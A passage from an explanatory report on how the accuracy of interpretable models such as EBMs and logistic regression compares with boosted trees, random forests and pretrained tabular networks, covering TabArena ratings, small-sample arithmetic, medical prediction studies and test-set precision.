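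The ranking for numerical outcomes was clear: the EBM came first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN, and a linear regression that included squares and products of the inputs. Ordinary linear models, single trees and nearest neighbours came last. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, and its scores were not significantly different from the EBM's. This matters for the debate about readability because a person can work out a short formula's output by hand, which is hardly possible with an EBM that has dozens of curves and heatmaps.

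For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated within each outcome, was clearly behind. The other five methods overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them. Optimal sparse trees, the kind Rudin's group developed, were about as accurate as ordinary greedy trees, or slightly less so. They had fewer branches but took about 100 times longer to train. On these datasets, a better search made trees easier to read but not more accurate, which is further evidence that CART's search is not the reason for trees' weak accuracy.

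Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties to predict how hard it would be to model. They trained a forest on some datasets and tested it on others. The forest explained 64% of the variation in the models' average score for numerical outcomes, but only 28% for yes-or-no outcomes. It could rarely predict which of two transparent classifiers would do better. This casts some doubt on the five properties that Goethals and her colleagues found, since they fitted their regression to all 90 datasets and did not test it on new ones. A lender would do better to train both kinds of model than to guess the gap from a dataset's properties.

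Billa and colleagues did not include a black-box model, so they did not measure the gap itself, but their results show how a team can exaggerate it. When the outcome is a number, a team whose only interpretable models are a linear regression and a small tree leaves out the ones that do best. The models' settings also matter. IGANN's developers had earlier found that it could beat the EBM, but Billa and colleagues point out that the developers had run the EBM without any pairs of inputs.

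### TabArena's ratings

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables, is the most careful comparison of EBMs with modern black boxes. Its team has no stake in the EBM. They started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks, which two team members checked by hand. They rejected duplicates, simulated data, tables made from images, and data where a random split would be misleading, such as records that should stay in time order. They also required between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Only 51 datasets passed: 30 with a yes-or-no outcome, 8 with more than two categories, and 13 with a numerical outcome.

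The team tested 16 models. For most, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, from ranges they had agreed with the models' developers where possible. They chose among the settings by cross-validation inside the training data, to avoid picking a version that did well on the test set by luck. They repeated this process on 30 different splits of each small dataset and 9 of each larger one. Then they built an ensemble for each model by taking a weighted average of several versions with different settings.

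TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system that began in chess. The ratings come from head-to-head results, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A is rated D points above model B, the chance that A beats B on a dataset is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 400-point lead over another has a 91% chance of beating it on a dataset. The team fixed the scale by rating a random forest with default settings at 1,000. The winner is the model with the higher AUC when the outcome is yes-or-no, and the one with the lower RMSE when the outcome is numerical.

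The table gives ratings for seven of the models. The last column is the chance, calculated from the formula, that each model's ensemble version beats the EBM's. RealMLP is a neural network, and one of its developers is on the TabArena team.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Chance of beating the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 | 83% |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 | 80% |
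| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 | 76% |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 | 71% |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 | – |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 | 37% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 | 10% |

LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 Elo points. Since 10^(240/400) is about 4, LightGBM should win about four times for each loss, or on about 41 of the 51 datasets. With each model ranked by its best version, the EBM finished 11th of 16. It was behind all three boosted-tree programs but ahead of random forests, which Breiman had given an A+ for prediction, and far ahead of linear models.

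These figures come from the first version of the leaderboard. TabArena was still updating its rankings in 2026, and it now also covers data for which a random split is unsuitable. The EBM's rating depends partly on which other models are included, so it can change when models are added or removed.

The ratings also help explain why the EBM did so well in its developers' first tests. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same rating, and XGBoost is only slightly higher. Tuning and ensembling then add 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM. The default settings in the tests by Nori and colleagues and by Koike therefore probably favored the EBM. Even without tuning, CatBoost is rated 140 points above the best EBM, and it trains in about 7 seconds per 1,000 rows, while tuning and ensembling the EBM takes about 22 minutes. For an analyst with little time who cares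 only about accuracy, that is a good reason to choose the black box.

### How much accuracy the losses cost

An Elo rating does not show how much a model wins or loses by. An AUC of 0.901 beats 0.900 just as surely as 0.990 does. For this reason Erickson and colleagues also report a measure they call improvability. For each dataset it is:

(model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error × 100%

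For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 and the best model has 0.92, their errors are 0.10 and 0.08, so the first model's improvability is 20%. The team averages improvability over all the datasets, and lower is better.

The ensembled EBM has an improvability of 14.4%, compared with 6.4% for RealMLP, 8.3% for LightGBM, 14.9% for random forests and 30.6% for linear models. No model's improvability is close to zero, because the best model differs from one dataset to the next.

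These averages give a rough estimate of the loss in AUC. If the lender's EBM has an AUC of 0.900, its error is 0.100. The best of all the models would have an error 14.4% lower, or about 0.086, which is an AUC of about 0.914. But the lender cannot know in advance which model will be best, so a single black box is a fairer comparison. The two improvability figures imply that LightGBM's error is about 7% lower than the EBM's, which would give it an AUC of about 0.907. If the lender drew 1,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, LightGBM would rank about 907 of them correctly and the EBM about 900.

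By the same calculation, LightGBM's AUC would be about 0.813 if the EBM's were 0.80, and about 0.953 if the EBM's were 0.95. These figures only indicate the usual scale of the gap, because the average mixes different kinds of error and hides a lot of variation between datasets. The gap may be smaller for yes-or-no outcomes than for numerical ones, where XGBoost had its clearest lead in the tests of CALM.

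A difference of 7 pairs in 1,000 could cost a national bank with millions of loans a lot of money, but a credit union that makes 300 loans a year would probably never notice it. The credit union might gain more from an analyst who spots an error in one of the EBM's curves.

### Whether an ensemble of EBMs is still readable

The EBM's rating of 1,292 belongs to a weighted average of many EBMs, which sounds like a black box. However, an average of sums is also a sum. If the ensemble gives the k-th EBM a weight of wₖ, and the weights add up to 1, then for the curves:

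Σₖ wₖ [βₖ + Σⱼ fₖⱼ(xⱼ)] = Σₖ wₖβₖ + Σⱼ [Σₖ wₖ fₖⱼ(xⱼ)]

The last bracket depends only on input j, so it is a single curve. The lender can average all the debt curves into one, all the income curves into another, and so on, which gives an ordinary EBM. The EBM software already does something similar when it trains on 16 different samples of the data.

Merging EBMs has two complications. First, EBMs with different settings may select different pairs of inputs, and the merged model needs a heatmap for every pair that any of them used, which could be as many as 78 with 13 inputs. Second, for yes-or-no outcomes, ensembles usually average probabilities instead of scores, so the merged curves would describe the ensemble only approximately, like a post-hoc explanation. Suppose two EBMs give an applicant scores of 0 and 4, which correspond to chances of default of 50% and 98%. The average chance is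 74%, but the average score is 2, which corresponds to 88%. The lender could avoid this mismatch by using the merged model itself to make the decisions, after testing its accuracy.

Skipping the ensemble is probably simpler. The tuned EBM is rated 56 points lower, so it would lose to the ensemble on about 58% of datasets, and its improvability is 15.0%, compared with 14.4% for the ensemble. The tuned EBM is also an average of eight EBMs, which share the same settings but use different parts of the training data. The lender can merge them in the same way.

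### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of models has the largest effect. Based only on TabArena's ratings for the ensembles, we would expect random forests to beat EBMs on 37% of datasets and LightGBM to beat linear models on 97%. Both comparisons are between a popular black box and a popular transparent model. Goethals and her colleagues left out the strongest models of both kinds, so we can't tell from their 69% how EBMs compare with boosted trees.

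Limits on model size also matter, and they differed widely between studies. Goethals and her colleagues allowed at most seven parts. Billa and colleagues allowed ordinary decision trees to be up to six splits deep, which permits as many as 64 leaves. In TabArena, the EBM had no size limit meant to keep it readable. A claim that transparent models are nearly as accurate as black boxes may be true of an EBM with 60 plots but false of a rule list with five rules. TabArena includes no small trees or rule lists, so its results can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a court or clinic would lose by requiring a model that fits on an index card.

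The datasets also differ. PMLB includes simulated tables, and one built on a pattern like the ten-switch lamp would show a very large gap that a lender might never see in practice. Kruschel's team, Billa's team and TabArena mixed numerical and yes-or-no outcomes in different proportions. Erickson and colleagues found that only 39 of the 300 datasets in the earlier study behind TALENT met their standards. That makes CoGA²M's result on TALENT less reassuring, although nobody has shown that the rejected datasets favour additive models. TabArena excludes tables with fewer than 500 training rows, where simple and flexible models may compare differently.

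The last difference is between counting wins and measuring margins. Suppose a black box beats an EBM by 0.001 in AUC on eight datasets and loses by 0.02 on two. It wins 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, but its average AUC is lower. Win counts can also hide a gap. At default settings the EBM and LightGBM should each win about half the time, but the EBM's improvability is 16.0% and LightGBM's is 13.3%, so the EBM tends to lose by more than it wins by.

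Most of the results are consistent once we separate how often a model wins from how much it wins by. Tuned boosted trees beat a tuned EBM on most datasets, usually by a small amount. Their lead over linear models is much larger, especially when the outcome is a number. Goethals and her colleagues also found a few datasets with very large gaps, so the lender has reason to train at least one good black box on its own records before deciding that an interpretable model would lose little accuracy.

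## Whether small datasets favour transparent models

TabArena leaves out tables with fewer than 500 training rows, but many real tables are smaller. Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) note in *PMLBmini* that the million tables in GitTables, a collection taken from GitHub, have 142 rows on average. The usual advice for tables this small is to choose a simple model, because a flexible one is more likely to fit noise in the sample.

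That advice applies to models trained from scratch, which learn only from the rows in the table. Pretrained models, which the next section covers, also use what they learned from other tables. Most of the large comparisons date from 2014 to 2024, and only a few newer studies have repeated any part of them.

### Where a flexible model overtakes a simple one

Suppose the lender can choose between two models. The simple one has 5 parameters and cannot quite express the true pattern, which costs it an approximation error of 0.05. The flexible one can express the pattern exactly but has 50 effective parameters. (The number of effective parameters measures how freely a model can follow the sample. A penalty on complexity can push it far below the number of values that the model stores.) Suppose also that estimation error is the number of parameters divided by the number of rows, n. The errors above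 the noise floor are then:

simple: 0.05 + 5/n

flexible: 50/n

| Rows | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| 900 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 3,000 | 0.052 | 0.017 |
| 30,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The two are equal when 45/n = 0.05, which gives 900 rows. The simple model wins below that and the flexible one wins above it. In general, the crossing point is:

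noise × (difference in parameters) / (difference in approximation error)

The noise in this example is 1. In ordinary linear regression, it would be the variance of the random part of the outcome. Doubling the noise moves the crossing point to 1,800 rows, so a dataset can have more rows and still count as "small" when the problem is noisier.

The flexible model needs fewer rows to overtake the simple one when the pattern is more non-linear. If the simple model's approximation error is 0.15, the flexible model overtakes it at 300 rows. If the error is 0.01, that happens at 4,500 rows, and if the simple model can express the pattern exactly, the flexible one never catches up.

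Extra inputs usually favour the simple model. Suppose the lender adds 20 useless columns to the original five. The simple model, with one parameter per input, now has 25 parameters, while the flexible one, with ten per input, has 250. The number of rows at which the two are equally accurate rises from 900 to 4,500.

Regularisation can undo much of this. If a penalty limits the original flexible model to 20 effective parameters and adds 0.01 to its approximation error, the flexible model overtakes the simple one at 375 rows.

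Small datasets favour transparent models only to the extent that those models have fewer effective parameters, not because people can read them. A logistic regression with 300 inputs has about 300 parameters, and on a small table it might be less accurate than a strongly regularised black box. An EBM with 40 curves may behave more like a flexible model than a simple one.

### Events per variable

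Medical researchers often judge whether a dataset is large enough by its events per variable, the number of cases with the outcome of interest divided by the number of candidate inputs. If 60 of 200 past loans defaulted and the lender has five inputs, it has 12 events per variable. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist from 2014, reports that researchers frequently recommend at least ten. The checklist counts every term the modeller examines, including interactions. If the lender also tries all ten pairs of inputs, it has 15 terms and only four events for each.

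*Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* (2025) found that only 4 of 25 studies reached ten events per variable. Counting only the predictors in the final model can also inflate this ratio. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026) lists a decision tree built from the records of 244 women, 122 of whom developed diabetes after a pregnancy. The review gives it 20.3 events per predictor because the final tree used six blood measurements. But the researchers started with 182 candidates, so the figure is 0.7 by the checklist's definition. The tree may be easy to read, but with so many candidates, it could include measurements that matched the outcome by luck.

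In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) ran an early test of how much data five methods need: logistic regression, CART, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests. They started with records of 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each set of records between 6 and 20 times, fitted a model to the enlarged set, and used the model's predicted risks to generate new outcomes at random. They did this with each of the five methods in turn, so that no method always had the advantage. They then trained all five on samples of increasing size, starting at 200 patients, drawn from one half of the records, and tested them on the other half.

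The AUC of logistic regression levelled off at about 20 to 50 events per variable. The researchers also measured "optimism", the AUC on the training data minus the AUC on the test data. For the brain injury patients, the optimism of logistic regression fell below 0.01 at 18 to 23 events per variable. A random forest needed 163 when a forest had generated the outcomes, and otherwise its optimism never fell below 0.01. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that the modern methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

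On the test data, the random forests did about as well as logistic regression, despite their high optimism. A random forest can fit its training rows almost perfectly, so its training AUC is very high even when it predicts new cases only moderately well. High optimism is therefore a good reason to ignore training scores, but it does not show that the forests predict badly. Single CART trees were stable but predicted poorly on the test data, so the experiment also counts against a common transparent model. The researchers used default settings where they could, and acknowledged that their data contained little non-linearity, which limited the advantage of flexible methods. On the other hand, copies of the same patient could appear in both the training and test halves, which helps any model that can memorise patients.

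### A crossing point in simulated patients

Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, ran a similar experiment with tuned models and a more useful measure, the average difference between predicted and true risk. They used records of 217,216 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a related condition, 6.3% of whom died there. They knew each patient's true risk because they too generated new outcomes from fitted models.

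The table compares logistic regression with boosted trees, each with ten inputs. A boosted model generated the outcomes in the middle columns, and a "neutral" formula that matched neither model generated those in the last two. Errors are in percentage points of risk.

| Patients | Deaths per input | Regression, boosted outcomes | Boosting, boosted outcomes | Regression, neutral outcomes | Boosting, neutral outcomes |
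|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 7.5 | 2.38 | 2.37 | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| 2,005 | 12.6 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.63 | 2.79 |
| 4,225 | 26.6 | 1.93 | 1.49 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 8,138 | 51.3 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| 15,105 | 95.1 | 1.79 | 1.01 | 2.35 | 2.15 |

With neutral outcomes, the regression was more accurate on small samples, the two models were level at 4,225 patients, and boosting was more accurate after that. When a boosted model generated the outcomes, the two were already level at 1,182 patients. When a logistic regression generated them, boosting never caught up, and its error with 15,105 patients was still 1.76 points, against 0.41 for the regression. This matches the 900-row example and shows that the sample size at which boosting catches up can vary widely with the true pattern, even when the number of inputs stays the same.

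Random forests fit this pattern less well. When the outcomes were simulated from a random forest, the random forest model had the lowest error at every sample size, even the smallest. In most of the other tests on these patients, it was far behind, even with the largest samples. This was partly because the software estimated a patient's risk as the share of trees that predicted death. Deaths were rare, so for most patients no tree predicted death and the estimated risk was zero.

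The result also depends on which transparent model researchers test. In a second dataset, of 54,081 patients with heart failure, risk did not rise linearly with the numerical inputs, so Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues added a logistic regression with a curve for each of those inputs, which is a kind of GAM. With 2,922 patients and outcomes generated by a boosted model, the plain regression had an error of 3.9 points, the version with curves 3.3, and boosting 2.5. With outcomes generated by a forest, the version with curves had the lowest error at that size. The team did not test an EBM, which might have done well on the neutral outcomes because the formula behind them consisted of effects for single inputs and pairs.

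Newer work has mostly tried to replace the rule of ten. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (2016) had already argued that the right size depends on more than events per variable. Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, trained forests, LightGBM and XGBoost on thousands of samples from 13 large health datasets and built a calculator from the results. It predicts the necessary sample size better than the common rules of thumb, but one of its main targets is only 85% of the AUC that the model would reach on the full dataset, so a model that could reach 0.80 passes with 0.68. Even for that target, the calculator's median error for LightGBM is 25%. It covers only black-box models, so a hospital can't use it to decide when to switch from a regression.

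### Studies of real patients and families

Simulation results depend on how the researchers generate the outcomes, a problem that real records avoid. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight events per input, so most of these datasets were small by the standards above.

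The reviewers found 282 comparisons and checked each for five signs of bias, including a faulty or unclear test procedure and different inputs for the two models. In the 137 comparisons with at least one sign, machine learning was clearly ahead, by an average of 0.34 on a logit scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. In the 145 comparisons with none, the average difference was 0.00.

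The contrast suggests that careless testing accounts for much of machine learning's apparent advantage in medicine, but it does not show that the two approaches are equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the cleaner comparisons runs from −0.18 to 0.18. If the regression had an AUC of 0.80, this interval would be consistent with a machine-learning AUC anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83. A gap of 0.007, the TabArena estimate for LightGBM and the EBM, would be too small to detect.

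Christodoulou and colleagues also counted single decision trees as machine learning. Trees were the most common method in the review and did worse than all the others, so a weak transparent model lowered the average for the black boxes. The reviewers did not test whether the difference between the two approaches depends on sample size. They suggested that this would need a study that varies the conditions on the same datasets.

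The 2025 review *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* found a similar pattern in models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from clot removal. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), while machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The reviewers think small samples and overfitting probably explain the weak results. The same problems could explain some of the very strong ones, since few of these models had been tested much on patients from outside the original datasets.

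The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, tested the question in social science. About 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, such as school grades and eviction. They had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, and half of the families were available for training. The best entries predicted poorly and were only slightly better than a regression with four inputs that an expert had chosen. Because there were far more variables than families, it is hard to say whether the black boxes had too few examples or the data held little information about the outcomes. The organisers scored the entries on families that no team had seen, which rules out the faulty testing that affected many of the medical studies.

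### Benchmarks of small tables

PMLBmini contains the 44 datasets in PMLB that have a yes-or-no outcome and at most 500 rows. The median dataset has 204 rows and nine inputs. Knauer and colleagues used it to compare four black boxes with a logistic regression that penalises large weights. Two of the black boxes, AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon, try many models and combine the best ones. The other two are pretrained neural networks.

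The regression matched or beat the best black box on 16% of the datasets, came within 1% of the best AUC on 34%, and came within 3% on 55%. This is impressive for such a simple model, particularly since the researchers picked the best of four black boxes on each dataset by its test score. But on the other 45% of the datasets, the regression was more than 3% behind, which is a large gap compared with the differences between models on TabArena.

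Some of the gaps were much larger than 3%. On a dataset called "irish", with 500 rows and five inputs, the regression had an AUC of 0.83 and AutoGluon had 1.00. On one with 163 samples of glass, the AUCs were 0.72 and 0.91. The regression did better on data from 87 patients with lupus, with 0.85 to AutoGluon's 0.77. Overall, AutoPrognosis ranked significantly higher than the regression, but AutoGluon did not.

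The regression did not fall steadily further behind AutoPrognosis as datasets grew, so sample size alone did not determine their relative accuracy. For datasets with up to 100 rows, the median AUC was 0.85 for the regression and 0.86 for AutoPrognosis. For those with 101 to 200 rows, it was 0.78 and 0.89. Above 400 rows, both had a median of 0.99. These three groups contain only 12, 10 and 5 datasets, so the pattern may depend mostly on which problems happened to fall into each group.

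Knauer and colleagues also ran three boosted-tree programs at their default settings, and none had a higher median AUC than the regression. This result reflects the settings more than boosting itself. LightGBM's AUC was exactly 0.50 on each of the six smallest datasets, which have 32 to 57 rows. By default, LightGBM requires at least 20 rows in every leaf, so it needs at least 40 to make a split. Three-fold cross-validation left at most 38 rows for training on these datasets, and LightGBM therefore gave every case the same prediction.

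One of those six datasets, parity5, has the same pattern as the lamp with many switches. It has five yes-or-no inputs and lists each of the 32 possible combinations once. XGBoost's AUC was 0.19, far worse than chance. Changing any one input reverses the outcome, so a held-out combination's closest neighbours in the training data all have the opposite outcome. A model that predicts from similar cases will therefore be wrong nearly every time.

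### Evidence that few rows do not help

*Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared a black box with a transparent model on 243 real datasets and found no link between the number of rows and the gap in accuracy. The random forest, run at its default settings, was more accurate on 69% of the datasets. On average, it led by 2.9 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUC.

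The correlation between the forest's lead and the number of rows was indistinguishable from zero (−0.03), but when the researchers grouped the datasets by size, the forest tended to do better on the smaller ones. The forest's lead was more strongly correlated with the number of inputs (0.33) and with the ratio of inputs to rows (0.25). On datasets with fewer than five inputs, the forest did comparatively badly.

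*Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) reports a similar result. Across 556 datasets, a random forest had an average AUC of 0.87 and a plain logistic regression 0.81. Among the 277 datasets with 50 to 2,500 rows and 5 to 110 variables, the averages were 0.86 and 0.78, so the gap was slightly wider on the smaller datasets. Dataset size was also not among the five properties that predicted the gap in the study by Goethals and colleagues.

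These findings conflict with the simple small-data argument more than with the arithmetic behind it. Couronné and colleagues used logistic regression without any penalty on large weights. With 50 inputs and 200 rows, such a regression fits about 50 parameters freely, while a forest averages hundreds of trees, which cancels much of the error in each. The forest may then have the lower estimation error despite being unreadable. That would explain why its lead grew with the ratio of inputs to rows. Breiman saw the same effect on a small scale in his hepatitis data, where the regression improved when he cut it from 19 inputs to one.

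Comparing different datasets is also a weak way to study the effect of size, because a 200-row dataset and a 20,000-row one usually come from different kinds of problem. Drawing smaller samples from a single dataset avoids this. Couronné and colleagues drew samples of 500 to 10,000 rows from a medical dataset with 11,183 rows and seven inputs. Both models improved slightly with more rows, and the difference between them hardly changed. But 500 rows is already a lot for seven inputs, and a result from one dataset may not hold for others.

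A lender with 200 loans has good reason to limit how closely its model can fit the data, but much less reason to assume that a plain regression will do this best. A regression with a penalty, or with a few inputs chosen in advance, is a better candidate than one that uses every available column.

### When knowledge replaces examples

A transparent model can also need fewer examples because its designers have built in what experts already know. FlowXAI, presented in July 2026, helps doctors identify types of B cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, from a test that measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. It works through diagnostic questions in an order based on clinical practice and reports how far to trust each answer. In tests on 19,493 blood samples, it performed about as well as a deep-learning system, with about a hundredth as many training samples.

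FlowXAI is the most striking recent example of a transparent system that learns from few cases. It needed fewer training samples partly because an automatic procedure first removed untypical ones, and a laboratory with only a few dozen samples may not be able to discard any. The comparison also didn't test a deep network with the same expert knowledge built in. FlowXAI did better than the network on the cases where FlowXAI's confidence was high, but most classifiers score higher when they can set aside the hard cases. The evaluation used past records, so the system still needs a trial in routine use.

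### How little a small test set can show

The same shortage of rows that makes a model hard to fit makes it hard to test. If a model is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy on N test cases is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / N)

With 50 test cases, that is 5.7 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91%.

Testing two models on the same cases makes a difference in accuracy easier to detect, because both tend to get the easy cases right, but a small test can still miss a real difference. Suppose model A is right on 42 of 50 loans and model B on 38. They disagree on eight loans, of which A gets six right and B gets two. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time, so a researcher would report "no significant difference" between models that are 8 percentage points apart. The gap may be due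 to chance, or it may be real and the test too small to confirm it. Such a result is therefore very weak evidence that a transparent model is as accurate as a black-box one.

Estimating AUC precisely takes even more cases when the outcome is rare. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues used the patients with heart attacks and related conditions to check a formula for test set size. For a model with an AUC of 0.86, the formula gives 880 patients, including 55 who die, to keep the standard error below 0.025, and 5,525 patients to keep it below 0.010. The formula was cautious, since the standard errors in their simulations were only 0.018 and 0.007, but few small studies have test sets near either size.

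Cross-validation on all 200 loans, instead of a single test set of 50, cuts the standard error from 5.7 points to about 2.8. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits, as Couronné and colleagues did ten times for each dataset, removes the effect of any particular split. However many times the lender repeats it, the standard error stays near 2.8 points, because the result still depends on which 200 loans were sampled.

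Repeating cross-validation can also make an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. Ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation produce 50 scores, each from 40 loans, but the scores are not independent because every round uses the same 200 loans. An analyst who treats them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points, about a third of the true figure.

Cross-validation can also favour the wrong model near a crossing point. In the example at the start of this section, the flexible model has the lower error with 1,000 rows, 0.050 against 0.055. But five-fold cross-validation trains each model on only 800 rows, where the simple model still has the lower error, so the simple model would be chosen even if the error estimates had no noise.

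Pooling many datasets averages out the luck of each. Couronné and colleagues give a formula for how many are necessary to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the usual 5% significance level:

number of datasets ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is how much the difference varies from one dataset to another. If σ is 0.1, detecting an average difference of 0.05 takes 32 datasets, detecting 0.02 takes 197, and detecting 0.007 takes about 1,600. At the same σ, a collection of 44 datasets can reliably detect only differences of about 0.04 or more. Knauer and colleagues had this problem when they left out the 45% of their datasets that the developers of one pretrained network had already used. No difference between any two methods was then significant, including AutoPrognosis's earlier lead over the regression.

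The 44 datasets in PMLBmini hold about 40 independent problems, because some are versions of the same data. "heart_c" and "cleve", both with 303 rows, come from the same Cleveland clinic records. PMLBmini also has two versions each of a Hungarian heart dataset, a horse colic dataset, and a dataset of votes in the US Congress. Pooling results across datasets doesn't correct a mistake that affects them all in the same direction, such as using a regression without a penalty or a boosting program that cannot split.

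Even with a perfect average, the lender would still have to choose a model for its own 200 loans. Cross-validation on those loans can reveal a gap of 10 points but will usually miss one of 2. If the readable model and the black box score within a few points of each other, the lender can choose the readable one without going against the evidence, but it should not tell customers that the two are equally accurate.

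## Whether pretrained black-box models now lead on small datasets

By late 2026, tabular foundation models led the main leaderboards, including the parts that cover small datasets. These neural networks are pretrained on millions of other tables, usually synthetic ones, before being applied to a user's data. The advice to keep a model simple on a small dataset assumes that the model has only that dataset to learn from, so it doesn't account for this pretraining. The pretrained networks are at least as hard to interpret as the boosted trees they overtook.

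### Training on invented tables

The best-known tabular foundation model is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, and TabICL is a widely used rival. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe the whole recipe for a model that builds on the second version of TabICL:

1. A program invents a table. It chooses the number of rows and columns and draws a random diagram of causes and effects. Each point in the diagram applies a random function, smooth or jagged, to the values of the points that feed into it. The program reveals some points as input columns and one as the outcome, and hides the rest. It discards tables whose inputs carry too little signal about the outcome.
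2. The network practises on the table. It receives some of the rows with their outcomes and the others without, and predicts the missing outcomes. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, then moves on to new tables. At 64 tables per step and 550,000 steps, that makes about 35 million tables.
3. A user supplies a real table. The lender enters 200 past loans with their outcomes, plus a new application. The network outputs a chance of default without any further training.

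The weights stay fixed in the last step, so the network has to either use the 200 loans for each prediction or store a summary of them. Researchers call this in-context learning, the same term they use when a chatbot learns a task from examples in its prompt.

Much of the network's performance comes from the invented tables it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues kept the design of the older TabICL network and changed only the program that generates the tables. On TabArena's 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, the network's Elo rating rose by 228 points, which means it would be expected to beat the old version about 79% of the time. On the 38 datasets with categorical outcomes, the same change added only 12 points.

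### Averaging over plausible patterns

During pretraining, the penalty for each held-out case is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the outcome that occurred. Write D for the labelled rows, x for the new case, y for its outcome and φ for one process that could have generated the table. Over all the invented tables, the predictions with the lowest average penalty are:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | D)

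The sum is a Bayesian average of the predictions from every process that the program can generate. Each prediction is weighted by p(φ | D), which is proportional to how common the process is among the generated tables times how probable the labelled rows are under that process.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can generate only two kinds of loan table. In 60% of them, risk follows a simple rule that gives the new applicant a 40% chance of default. In the rest, it follows a complicated rule that gives an 80% chance. If the lender's 200 loans are three times as probable under the simple rule as under the complicated one, the rules are weighted 0.6 × 3 to 0.4 × 1, or 82% to 18%. The averaged prediction is 0.82 × 40% + 0.18 × 80%, or about 47%.

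Now suppose the tangled rule is true, and each new loan is on average 2% more probable under it. After another 200 loans, the evidence for it has grown by a factor of 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. Its weight is then 92% and the prediction is 77%.

A real network never lists the candidate processes or computes their weights. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes the first TabPFN as approximating Bayesian inference in a single pass. An approximation can be poor for a table unlike those the network was trained on.

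### A lower crossing point

A small decision tree or sparse regression avoids fitting noise because it can't express complicated patterns. The average described above gives those patterns little weight until the data support them, so it gets much of the same protection without ruling them out. This weakens the statistical case for simple models on small datasets, but wanting a model that people can check is still a reason to use one.

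In the earlier example, a flexible model with 50 effective parameters overtook a simple one at 900 rows. If pretraining cuts the effective parameters to 10, the flexible model's error drops from 50/n to 10/n, and it overtakes the simple model at 100 rows. At 300 rows, the flexible model's error falls from 0.167 to 0.033, while the simple model's stays at 0.067.

Pretraining can also add error. If real loans differ from the invented tables in a way that adds 0.02 to the network's error however many rows it receives, the crossing point moves back up to about 167 rows. Cheng and colleagues identify one likely mismatch, though they have not measured its effect. The program discards tables with very weak signals, so the network may do worse on noisy problems, which they call "exactly the regime of many real-world datasets". Rudin expects simple models to match any other model on such problems.

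### TabPFN from 2023 to 2026

The first TabPFN handled only clean numerical tables with up to 1,000 rows. Version 2, which Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, could also handle categorical features, missing values and up to 10,000 rows. According to the *TabPFN-3* report, version 2 was the first tabular foundation model to outperform tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

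The ratings in this table cover all 51 TabArena datasets and come from one leaderboard snapshot that Cheng and colleagues published in October 2026. The rating for version 2.5 is for a variant with extra training on real tables.

| Version | Year | Most rows | Most inputs | Elo, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 1,246 |
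| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,499 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,626 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 1,859 |

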